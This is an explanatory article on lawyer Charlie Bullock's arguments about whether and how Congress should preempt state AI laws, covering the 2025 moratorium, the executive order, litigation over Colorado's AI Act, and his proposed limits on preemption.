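# Charlie Bullock on whether and how Congress should preempt state AI laws

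## Who is Charlie Bullock, and what is Congress being asked to decide?

Charlie Bullock is a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, who writes about how Congress and the states should divide AI regulation. He thinks Congress should take the lead on frontier models, the most capable AI models, which only a few developers build. But he wants Congress to displace only the kinds of state rule that a federal policy covers, only once it knows what that policy is, and for perhaps two years at a time. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) drew this position from the history of airlines, electricity and other technologies, whose regulation the federal and state governments divided between them over decades.

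Charlie Bullock is Senior Policy Director for the U.S. Law and Policy team at LawAI, according to his staff profile, *Charlie Bullock*. He advises state and federal policymakers, holds a law degree from Yale, and has also written on whistleblower protection in AI and on what the courts' reduced deference to federal agencies means for AI regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote, "I am an AI safety guy," and explained that he mainly studies the serious risks that advanced AI might pose to national security and public safety. He judges bills mostly on catastrophic risk. He does not defend every state law. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) called Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which targeted discrimination by algorithms, "a pretty bad law."

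### Preemption, the patchwork and the vacuum

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains as requiring state laws to be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services." A state could no longer control fares, though it could still make zoning rules for its airports. Courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it occupies a whole field, which is called field preemption. They have read the Atomic Energy Act to bar states from regulating the construction and operation of nuclear power plants, although Bullock points out that many state laws about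 nuclear plants survived.

Congress has enacted no broad preemption of either kind for AI, and the states have kept legislating. The Brennan Center counted more than 149 key AI laws enacted since 2019 in at least 40 states, some under Republican governments and some under Democratic ones. A company that offers one model nationwide may have to follow many of these laws at once, a situation people call a patchwork. Congress has faced this problem with earlier technologies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reviewed that history and found three main motives for preemption: to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop outlier states from setting the rules for everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security.

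The opposite danger is that Congress bars the states from acting and sets no rules of its own. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. Bullock considers worries about state overregulation legitimate but speculative as of late 2025, because the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers.

Three state laws deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models, and they are the ones closest to Bullock's own work:

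- California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card for each release, and to report critical safety incidents such as the theft of a model's weights.
- New York's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes substantially the same transparency duties and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write further rules.
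- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) requires similar disclosures and adds an independent audit, for which the developer pays.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that someone will govern AI in any case and that the open question is whether Congress will build a clear national framework. Six months earlier, Bullock had warned that advocates of preemption were using "federal framework" as a euphemism for a ban on state AI policy, because federal AI policy is much more popular than such a ban.

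### How the question reached Congress

The fight has moved between Congress and the White House since the spring of 2025.

- May 2025: The House passed the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years. It sat inside H.R. 1, the large budget bill, and, as its advocates Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explained, it covered cities and counties too.
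- Summer 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, although its backers had already cut the term to five years and made it a condition of new broadband money.
- November 2025: Republican leaders in the House considered the annual defense bill as a new vehicle, a plan that Alvarez (2025) traces to reports of November 17. Nothing came of it. Writing after the Justice Department had turned to the courts in April 2026, the law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, described legislative preemption efforts as unsuccessful so far.
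- December 11, 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws.
- March 20, 2026: The White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," in the words that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), which paired federal rules with three years of preemption, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
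- July 23, 2026: The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, they drew from the larger draft. The bill's page in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows six sponsors, three from each party.

The bill's text is still changing. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would override state laws weaker than the bill but keep more protective ones. Because of the Senate filibuster, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass an ordinary bill in late 2025, so Bullock expected any new moratorium to come packaged with some substantive federal policy.

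### Why an executive order could not settle it

A draft of the executive order leaked on November 19, 2025, and Bullock published a legal analysis the next day. An executive order can announce the president's policy and instruct federal officials, but it is not a statute. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, stressed that a president generally cannot preempt state law unilaterally, and that the draft did not claim to. It relied on indirect methods instead. The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and agencies would look for grants to withhold from the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would look for grounds to preempt state laws under existing statutes. Each method requires a legal power that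 the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and Bullock examined whether that power existed.

The broadest theory relied on the dormant commerce clause, a limit on state laws that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. The limit applies even where Congress has passed no law. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that certain state AI laws violate it because they burden interstate commerce too heavily. If courts agreed, opponents of those laws would not need Congress to act.

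Bullock thinks the theory conflicts with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. He reads Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion to mean that a state law generally survives unless it purposefully discriminates against out-of-state businesses to favor local ones. He notes that even the theory's proponents typically concede that the AI laws they object to don't do this. They prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which left room to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

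Bullock also argues that the frontier laws survive the *Pike* balancing test. In *Pike*, the Court struck down a rule that required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. The rule served only the growers' interests, and the Court specified that it was not dealing with safety legislation. The frontier laws are safety legislation. Andreessen Horowitz answers that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to improve safety much. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, that New York's legislature made the opposite one by an overwhelming majority, and that under *Ross* such choices belong to elected representatives. This is the stronger half of his case because it holds even if a judge thinks the *Pike* test still applies. He concedes that a state could write an AI law that fails, for instance by exempting its own developers from burdens it puts on developers elsewhere. His November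 commentary called the legal theory against these laws "legally meritless", while his December commentary called it "legally dubious", though he still expected it to lose.

The task force was also meant to challenge state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. Bullock expected "slim pickings," because there was little federal AI regulation and because any company with a good preemption claim could already have sued without the government's help.

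The FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, presumably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The Communications Act gives the FCC authority over telecommunications services, which AI models are not. Bullock adds that creative readings of old statutes have become harder to defend since the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference (the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute) and began requiring clear authorization for major agency decisions. His most persuasive source is Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but studied the FCC route and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

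Bullock said in November that he didn't know enough about the FTC question to have a view, but he had formed one by December. The administration argued that laws like Colorado's force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups, and so conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. But the Colorado act covered only discrimination that was already "unlawful," and Bullock found nothing in it that required an untruthful output. An FTC policy statement would not preempt state law by itself, though he thought litigants would cite one.

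Bullock was much less sure about the order's grant provisions, which he considered the part most likely to change what states do. The clearest target was the federal broadband program known as BEAD, worth $42.45 billion. More than $21 billion of that might not be spent on building networks, which would put it within the order's reach. In November Bullock wrote that he was going to "cop out" and say he did not know whether the administration could withhold this money from states that regulate AI. After another month of research, his answer was that "no one knows for sure."

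The states can argue that Congress set a formula for distributing the money and never authorized officials to withhold it over an unrelated policy. A federal court in Rhode Island had just ruled for states in a similar case, after the Transportation Department tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. But Bullock found two obstacles in the broadband statute that his first commentary had missed. One provision exempts the program's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which removes the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. Another requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might also give in without any ruling, because years of delayed funding would hurt it even if it eventually won. He expected that pressure to work better on small conservative states than on California or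 New York.

### The signed order and what followed

The order that Trump signed was, in Bullock's words, "virtually identical" in substance to the leaked draft. It dropped passages that had attacked SB 53 by name and scoffed at catastrophic risk, which led Bullock to lower his estimate that the administration would go after laws like SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable." The final text also promised to spare child safety laws in the proposal that the White House would send to Congress, but not in the lawsuits or the grants.

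Legal experts interviewed for Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) shared his low opinion of the order's prospects and thought it rested on a flimsy reading of the Constitution. The order also did little to deter states, which were passing more AI legislation six months later, though of a more targeted kind, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

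Courts have so far barely tested Bullock's legal predictions. The main federal case concerned Colorado, the one state whose law the order singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI sued first, in April 2026, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department joined the suit on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department claimed the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by pushing developers to discriminate by race and sex. The order had not mentioned that clause or that theory. The argument was also narrow, because an equal protection ruling against an algorithmic discrimination law would presumably not have affected a transparency law like SB 53. This fits Bullock's doubt that anyone would find a winning argument for broad preemption.

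The court never ruled on the act. Jenner & Block reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce it against xAI while the company sought an injunction. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement focused on notifying consumers, so the law the administration most disliked was gone without a win in court. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, since Polis had disliked the act for so long that he had supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

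Elsewhere xAI has lost two early rounds on its own. In a free speech case, a federal judge in Minnesota refused in September to block a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In California, a district court declined to block a law on the disclosure of training data. The appeal concerns whether transparency is an important enough governmental interest, according to the description of the state's brief in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. As reported, neither decision bears on the dormant commerce clause.

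In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the agency has no such power. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

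Bullock's political forecasts are easier to check. He gave the defense bill maneuver little chance, and it failed. He also wrote that Congress would most likely decline to enact whatever proposal the White House sent it, and eight months after the March framework, Congress had not enacted it. His commerce clause argument has not been refuted, but that does not make it right. He thought it safe to predict that most discretionary grants would not be withheld. On whether the administration could lawfully withhold the broadband money, he said only that the states had "at least a decent chance" in court, and no single ruling could prove that wrong.

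## Why does Bullock oppose a broad ban on state AI laws?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a ban on state AI laws in the spring of 2025. They wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills since January, nearly eight a day and most of them in the states. They considered AI interstate commerce, and so a matter for Congress, which they wanted either to preempt state rules or to declare a "learning period moratorium," a pause in which policymakers could study what the technology needed. Congress might add some light federal rules too, but they called those details "secondary" to taking the power away from the states.

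Frazier and Thierer argued that costs would add up if several states imposed similar requirements. New York's RAISE Act, as then drafted, required an annual outside audit. They warned that if a handful of states copied it, a developer would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that month that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. Frazier and Thierer expected startups and open-source developers to suffer most, because they have the least money for lawyers.

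After the Senate removed the moratorium, Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, made a different complaint to a House subcommittee: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He argued that states cannot serve as laboratories that test policies for one another, as defenders of state regulation say they do, when companies everywhere have to follow the strictest large state. He also argued that state officials lack the classified information relevant to frontier safety. He would still let states keep their general laws against fraud and discrimination, and their own policies on AI in policing, schools and elections.

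### How heavy is the burden?

Bullock replies that a count of bills measures very little, because most bills fail and he expected the vast majority of those that pass to place no meaningful burden on developers. The advocates' own figures support his claim that most bills fail. In the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, Frazier and Thierer later counted over 1,200 proposals in 2025, of which more than 180, or roughly 15 percent, passed.

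Most state AI laws passed in 2024 were narrow, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment. Forty-one states enacted 107 AI laws that year. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, seventeen dealt with political advertising, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado put significant duties on developers.

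This doesn't fully answer Thierer's complaint, because one demanding California law could matter more than a hundred laws that create study commissions. Bullock was also describing late 2025, and the audit that Illinois now requires is the kind of duty Frazier and Thierer feared would multiply.

Bullock concedes that early regulation can lock in bad rules, and that this "bolsters the case for proactive and early preemption." Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a state rule that outlasted preemption. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. When Congress overrode state emission rules in 1967, it let California keep its own and seek waivers, and carmakers have faced two standards since. Bullock calls fears of lock-in speculative, but he says the same of existential risk from AI, which is even-handed for someone in AI safety.

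### The broadband money

The Senate's version of the moratorium had its own problems. Its sponsors wanted to pass it in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule confines such bills to spending and revenue. So they tied the ban to a grant, offering states another $500 million through the BEAD broadband program on the condition that any state that took a share stop enforcing its AI laws.

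*The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) showed that this seemingly small, voluntary bargain could put much more than the new grants at risk. (Mackenzie Arnold is Bullock's co-author on LawAI's two commentaries about the Senate text.) One subsection limited the condition to money made available after the bill's enactment. But the bill also amended the program's rules on "deobligation," which means withdrawing money that the government has already committed. The amendment let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the ban. Nothing limited those words to the new grants, so the existing $42.45 billion was at risk too.

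Suppose a state was due to receive $800 million and accepted $10 million more. If one of its laws later turned out to violate the ban, even unintentionally, the state could lose all $810 million. Across the whole program, about $85 of existing funding was at risk for every new dollar.

Even a state that refused the new money could become subject to the ban. The department could already withdraw a grant for poor performance or wasteful spending. If it then awarded the money again, the ban would apply to the new award.

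Senator Ted Cruz, who led the Commerce Committee, disputed part of this. His office said the extra money was optional and that only states taking it could lose their existing grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). This accepts the main part of LawAI's reading, that a state could take a small amount of new money and lose a much larger existing grant. The disagreement was over whether a state could refuse the new money without risking its existing funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, argued that a late amendment would let the commerce secretary hold up a state's funding until it accepted the new money. In a second commentary, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) acknowledged that it was "not 100% certain" that a court would read the bill their way, but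 they thought it the most likely outcome.

Bullock and Arnold also asked who could enforce the ban. Some commentators assumed that only the commerce secretary could, and that he would decide how strictly to do so. Bullock and Arnold noted that under the key sentence, no participating state "may enforce" a law regulating AI. The sentence did not mention the Commerce Department, and nothing made the loss of funding the only penalty. The Airline Deregulation Act uses similar language, and courts have allowed private companies to sue under it to stop states from enforcing preempted laws, as in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992).

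AI companies could "probably" have done the same, they wrote. A company that expected a state to sue could have gone to federal court first and asked for a declaration that the law was unenforceable, or waited for the suit and raised the ban as a defense. A state that had taken a small grant might therefore have been unable to enforce its AI laws in court, even if the federal government never asked for any of the money back.

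Arnold and Bullock thought that private lawsuits also made the provision violate the Byrd rule. A state can promise not to enforce its laws in return for money, but lawsuits by companies that had no part in the grant are not a condition of the spending. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, nevertheless approved the provision on June 27, the day after they drafted their memo. Arnold and Bullock suggested adding a clause that made denial or withdrawal of the new money the only penalty, which would probably have fixed both problems. So the two commentaries are objections to a particular draft more than to preemption in general.

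### Which laws would a ban spare?

Advocates of the moratorium often reassured critics that it exempted "generally applicable" laws. In their June 2025 answers to common questions, Frazier and Thierer wrote that states could still enforce ordinary consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws against AI companies, so people would keep their core protections. How reassuring this is depends on what "generally applicable" means, and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that experts barely agree on that.

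A generally applicable law is supposed to be one that does not single out AI. SB 53 clearly fails this test because it puts duties specifically on AI developers, so a court would probably let a ban block it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is much harder to classify. It protects musicians by prohibiting the unauthorized reproduction of their voices by any technological means, not just AI, but Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had made cloned voices convincing. A court might spare the law based on its wording or let a ban block it based on its purpose. Bullock also asks whether older laws count as generally applicable if they were written without AI in mind but burden it more than other technologies.

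LawAI searched for court decisions that would settle these questions and found none that helped much. Bullock expects years of litigation, with different courts reaching different answers.

The Senate's attempt at a compromise had the same problem. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on an amendment to protect state laws on child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But Broadband Breakfast reports that it protected these laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law against voice cloning arguably puts such a burden on them. Frazier and Thierer suggested that instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" in lending. But the House moratorium also barred states from regulating automated decision systems, so even this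 law might have been challenged in court.

### Airlines and electricity

Better drafting might fix much of that, but Bullock's historical argument would apply even to a well-drafted ban. He first grants, in the moratorium's favor, that Congress has sometimes barred state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In the Airline Deregulation Act, Congress decided that competition would serve air travelers better than regulation, so it cut back both federal and state controls. Bullock thinks Congress got this right, and Thierer cites the same statute as a precedent for AI.

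They disagree about how broadly the precedent applies. By 1978 the states had been regulating aviation for decades, and the act left most of that regulation in place. State law still covered pilot licenses, damaged luggage, the duties of airport security staff and driving airplanes on public highways. Bullock writes that a ban on state laws regulating airplanes, the equivalent of the moratorium, would have been "totally out of the question."

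The other precedents that Frazier and Thierer offer are narrow too. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped certain state taxes. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from keeping companies out of the telecommunications business, a much narrower limit than barring them from regulating it. A 2004 law on commercial spaceflight restricted federal regulators, not the states. Where Congress has preempted very broadly, it has replaced state rules with federal ones. For instance, states may not add their own requirements for medical devices, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices in great detail.

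Bullock draws his argument about timing from the history of electricity regulation. Power first reached American homes in the 1880s as direct current, which companies had to generate within a few miles of the customer, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current then let companies build large plants and sell cheaper power over longer distances. States began to take over regulation from the cities in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales and transmission within a state to the states. State and local rules still cover the licensing of electricians and the depth of buried power lines.

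If Congress had banned state regulation of electricity in the 1890s, Washington would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their cables. Airport noise also involves both federal and local concerns, because it affects interstate travel and the people who live near the runway. Nobody could have sensibly divided responsibility for it a few years after the Wright brothers' first flight, because there were no jets or modern airports. Courts, Congress, federal agencies and local governments worked out the division once the noise existed.

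Bullock concludes from these cases, and from railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet, that nobody can fix the right division of authority in advance. The history alone doesn't prove this, since a policy that Congress has never tried might still work. Bullock accepts that the lack of precedent matters less than the reason for it. Legislators cannot assign responsibility for problems they don't know about, and if they forbid the states to act, they also lose the chance to learn from experience which state rules help and which get in the way. Advocates of a ban defend it as a learning period, but they don't address the problem that it would remove much of what policymakers could study.

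### Is AI a different case?

The pace of electricity regulation is an awkward model for AI, because half a century passed between the first electrified homes and the Federal Power Act, whereas AI models change substantially within a year. Bullock opposes a long ban partly because of this speed. Three years before he wrote, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so any division of authority fixed for five or ten years would soon be out of date. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a slow back-and-forth between Congress and the states can keep up with AI.

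Fu and Phillips-Robins give better evidence that Congress might act quickly against a single state's law. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that barred such state labels and set a far weaker standard. But experts widely thought that the labels addressed no real risk, and about half the states were considering similar rules, so the food industry had a strong reason to push for a federal law. A disputed AI safety law might not unite Congress in the same way.

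One objection is that a polarized Congress cannot legislate piece by piece. Bullock finds this reasonable and admits that narrow preemption may be harder to pass now than it was in the twentieth century. The Carnegie study suggests that state laws often break the deadlock. Car companies resisted national emission standards until New York and Pennsylvania considered following California. Food manufacturers asked Congress for uniform nutrition labels when states began writing their own in the late 1980s. State activity on AI has not yet broken the deadlock, so the objection has force. But it also counts against a broad ban, because a Congress too divided to pass narrow bills would struggle to fix a broad ban.

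Frazier and Thierer's best answer to the history is that software differs from physical goods. In the R Street Institute article, they contrast AI with the pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. They argue that a farmer can raise only some pigs to California's standard, but an AI company cannot afford to train separate models for California and Texas, and a small change in training can alter how the model behaves for everyone.

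This argument is persuasive about state rules on how to train a model, but much weaker against rules that don't require changing the model. A company can publish a single safety framework for the whole country, and an employer can tell job applicants in Colorado that it uses AI without changing what it does in Texas. Frazier and Thierer accept that some state rules may have no effect on AI elsewhere, but they think it is hard to separate those rules from the rest. Bullock prefers federal leadership on frontier models for a similar reason, that their development is largely interstate commerce. Electricity regulation fits this view, since Congress took over the wholesale market after power began to flow across state lines and left local business to the states.

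Fu and Phillips-Robins divide federal and state roles much as Bullock does. They consider building large models a national industry because it costs a great deal up front and little to serve each customer, while mortgage decisions and self-driving cars fall in areas that states already know well. They agree with Bullock on most points, and he quotes their study with approval, but they add a legal problem that he does not raise in his own history. They read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. If they are right, a ban with no federal rules attached might be unconstitutional. They also warn the technology industry to be careful what it asks for, because a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear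 Regulatory Commission.

### What each mistake would cost

Bullock accepts that his approach will let some bad state laws take effect, but he expects those laws to build support for preempting them. He cites Colorado's AI Act, which strengthened the case for broad preemption before anyone had to comply with it. By contrast, he thinks a ban would give Congress less reason to act, because industry would already have what it wanted and supporters of regulation would have nothing left to bargain with. If AI then caused serious harm, the public might demand much heavier rules than the states would have written.

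He gives no example of a ban that backfired this way, so that last step is a prediction. The Carnegie study shows that accidents can lead to strong federal regulation, as reactor accidents did in the 1960s, but in that case no ban on state regulation had been imposed beforehand to spare the industry.

Colorado has tested the other half of his argument. Its 2024 act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It also required risk management programs and impact assessments. Legislators delayed the act in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, after xAI had sued, so it never took effect. The replacement passed within two weeks of being introduced, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making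 Technology* (2026).

The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days. They can also ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

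This is fairly good evidence for Bullock. Colorado repealed and replaced the most burdensome state AI law in the country without any act of Congress, and other states had mostly declined to copy it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its own before passing it. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider worry about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's push for preemption as a sign of that worry. The threat of a federal ban may have been partly responsible for the change, which Bullock credits to the ordinary process. Companies also spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect.

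As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1, 2027 as the date Colorado's replacement law takes effect. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules, and complained that the state had not estimated what the rules would cost.

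## What kind of preemption would Bullock accept?

Bullock regards frontier AI companies' work as largely interstate commerce, because a few companies develop frontier models and offer them nationwide. He writes that in an ideal world, the federal government would do most of the regulating. So far, though, states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI director Christoph Winter and Bullock call the state transparency laws a second-best option. They would prefer a single federal standard but think it would be foolish to remove the state laws before one exists.

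### Why build federal capacity early?

In July 2026 Bullock gave another reason for wanting Congress to act. He argued that AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the government may then have to intervene heavily. In his view, only the federal government could realistically do that, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and because the Constitution makes national security its job. But no agency can build up the necessary expertise in days or even months, so he thinks Congress should start now, before anyone knows whether heavy intervention will be necessary.

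Winter and Bullock make the same case at greater length, arguing that governments should avoid overregulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. If AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, they reason, a program with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could still be worth funding. They worry much more about slowing innovation than about government spending, so they favor measures that place little burden on companies. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Hiring staff is harder for governments than collecting information, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, the US body that evaluates AI models, and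 they think even Britain spends too little.

Companies might benefit as well. Bullock (2026) wrote in the AI Frontiers newsletter that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently. He and Winter admit that officials could abuse new powers. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to punish the company over a contract negotiation by using emergency powers, so they don't recommend expanding emergency powers.

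The argument gained some support in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes no position on whether this was wise, but he objects that the government had to improvise with legal powers not designed for AI. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar complaint and warns that federal agencies may still lack the expertise to assess frontier models. That is a good reason to build capacity, but it also means that, for now, part of the federal government's advantage over the states is only hoped for. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run much of any new system, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

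The argument doesn't require preemption, since Congress could fund CAISI and hire engineers without changing state law. Bullock's reasons for preemption are separate. He thinks uniform rules are better in principle than a patchwork, and Republicans who support preemption would get it in return for accepting federal rules.

### Audits in Illinois

Bullock uses audits to illustrate the difference in capacity. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will check the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. Auditors must have relevant technical expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Financial auditors have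 had such standards for decades, but AEI says the country still needs a national standard for AI audits.

The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules, so auditors will have little guidance beyond the act itself. Because developers pay for the audits, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Eventually, he thinks, only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit will deter companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

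Under GAAIA, CAISI would instead license auditors, revoke licenses, and write rules on conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit. Its auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which goes further than checking compliance.

This comparison mixes two differences. Illinois could have given an agency rulemaking power, as New York did in the RAISE Act, so the lack of detailed rules is partly a drafting choice. Bullock's larger claim is that rulemaking power wouldn't be enough, because state agencies have little experience running complex technical programs for out-of-state companies and the Constitution may limit what they can demand. That is plausible, but nobody can test it in Illinois until the audits begin. California offers better evidence because SB 53 is already in force. Bullock points out that xAI complies with it by publishing a cursory framework,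 and the state has no realistic way to make the company publish more.

### The four rules

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock proposed four rules for preempting state AI laws.

**Preemption should be as broad as the federal policy that comes with it.** States then lose power only over problems that federal law addresses. Bullock doesn't insist on any particular policy, but he suggests several that he thinks would barely slow innovation:

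- a statute that establishes and funds CAISI;
- mandatory reporting of serious incidents involving frontier models;
- federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies;
- transparency requirements for frontier developers, along with duties to report to the government.

Winter and Bullock explain that transparency lets outside researchers examine what companies publish, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and other sensitive details. They think states can handle transparency reasonably well but generally can't process confidential reports securely. Bullock thinks a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's would probably be a bad idea.

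A more comprehensive federal system could justify broader preemption. Bullock's example of field preemption is nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Act displaced even state laws motivated by concern about radiation, though not every state law about nuclear plants. Similarly, a full federal safety regime for frontier models might displace every state law meant to make frontier development safe.

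**Bullock thinks preemption should cover fairly narrow, well-understood categories of state law.** Congress should have a decent idea of what it is abolishing. But a category can also be too narrow. Bullock jokes that a bill preempting state laws on AI in restaurants wouldn't improve if it covered only Italian restaurants.

**If Congress wants an area to go unregulated, it should decide that deliberately.** Most supporters of the moratorium said that Congress would write federal rules later, not that it had decided to leave AI unregulated. Bullock thinks a ban would make those rules less likely. He accepts deregulation where Congress has chosen it, as it did for airline fares. Congress also chose it in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which covered only state and local taxes on internet access and taxes that discriminated against online commerce (Weil 2025, *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI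 Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*).

**Preemption should leave room for revision.** Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely to reverse a mistaken ban. Technical definitions can also go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and Bullock wants short time limits on preemption itself.

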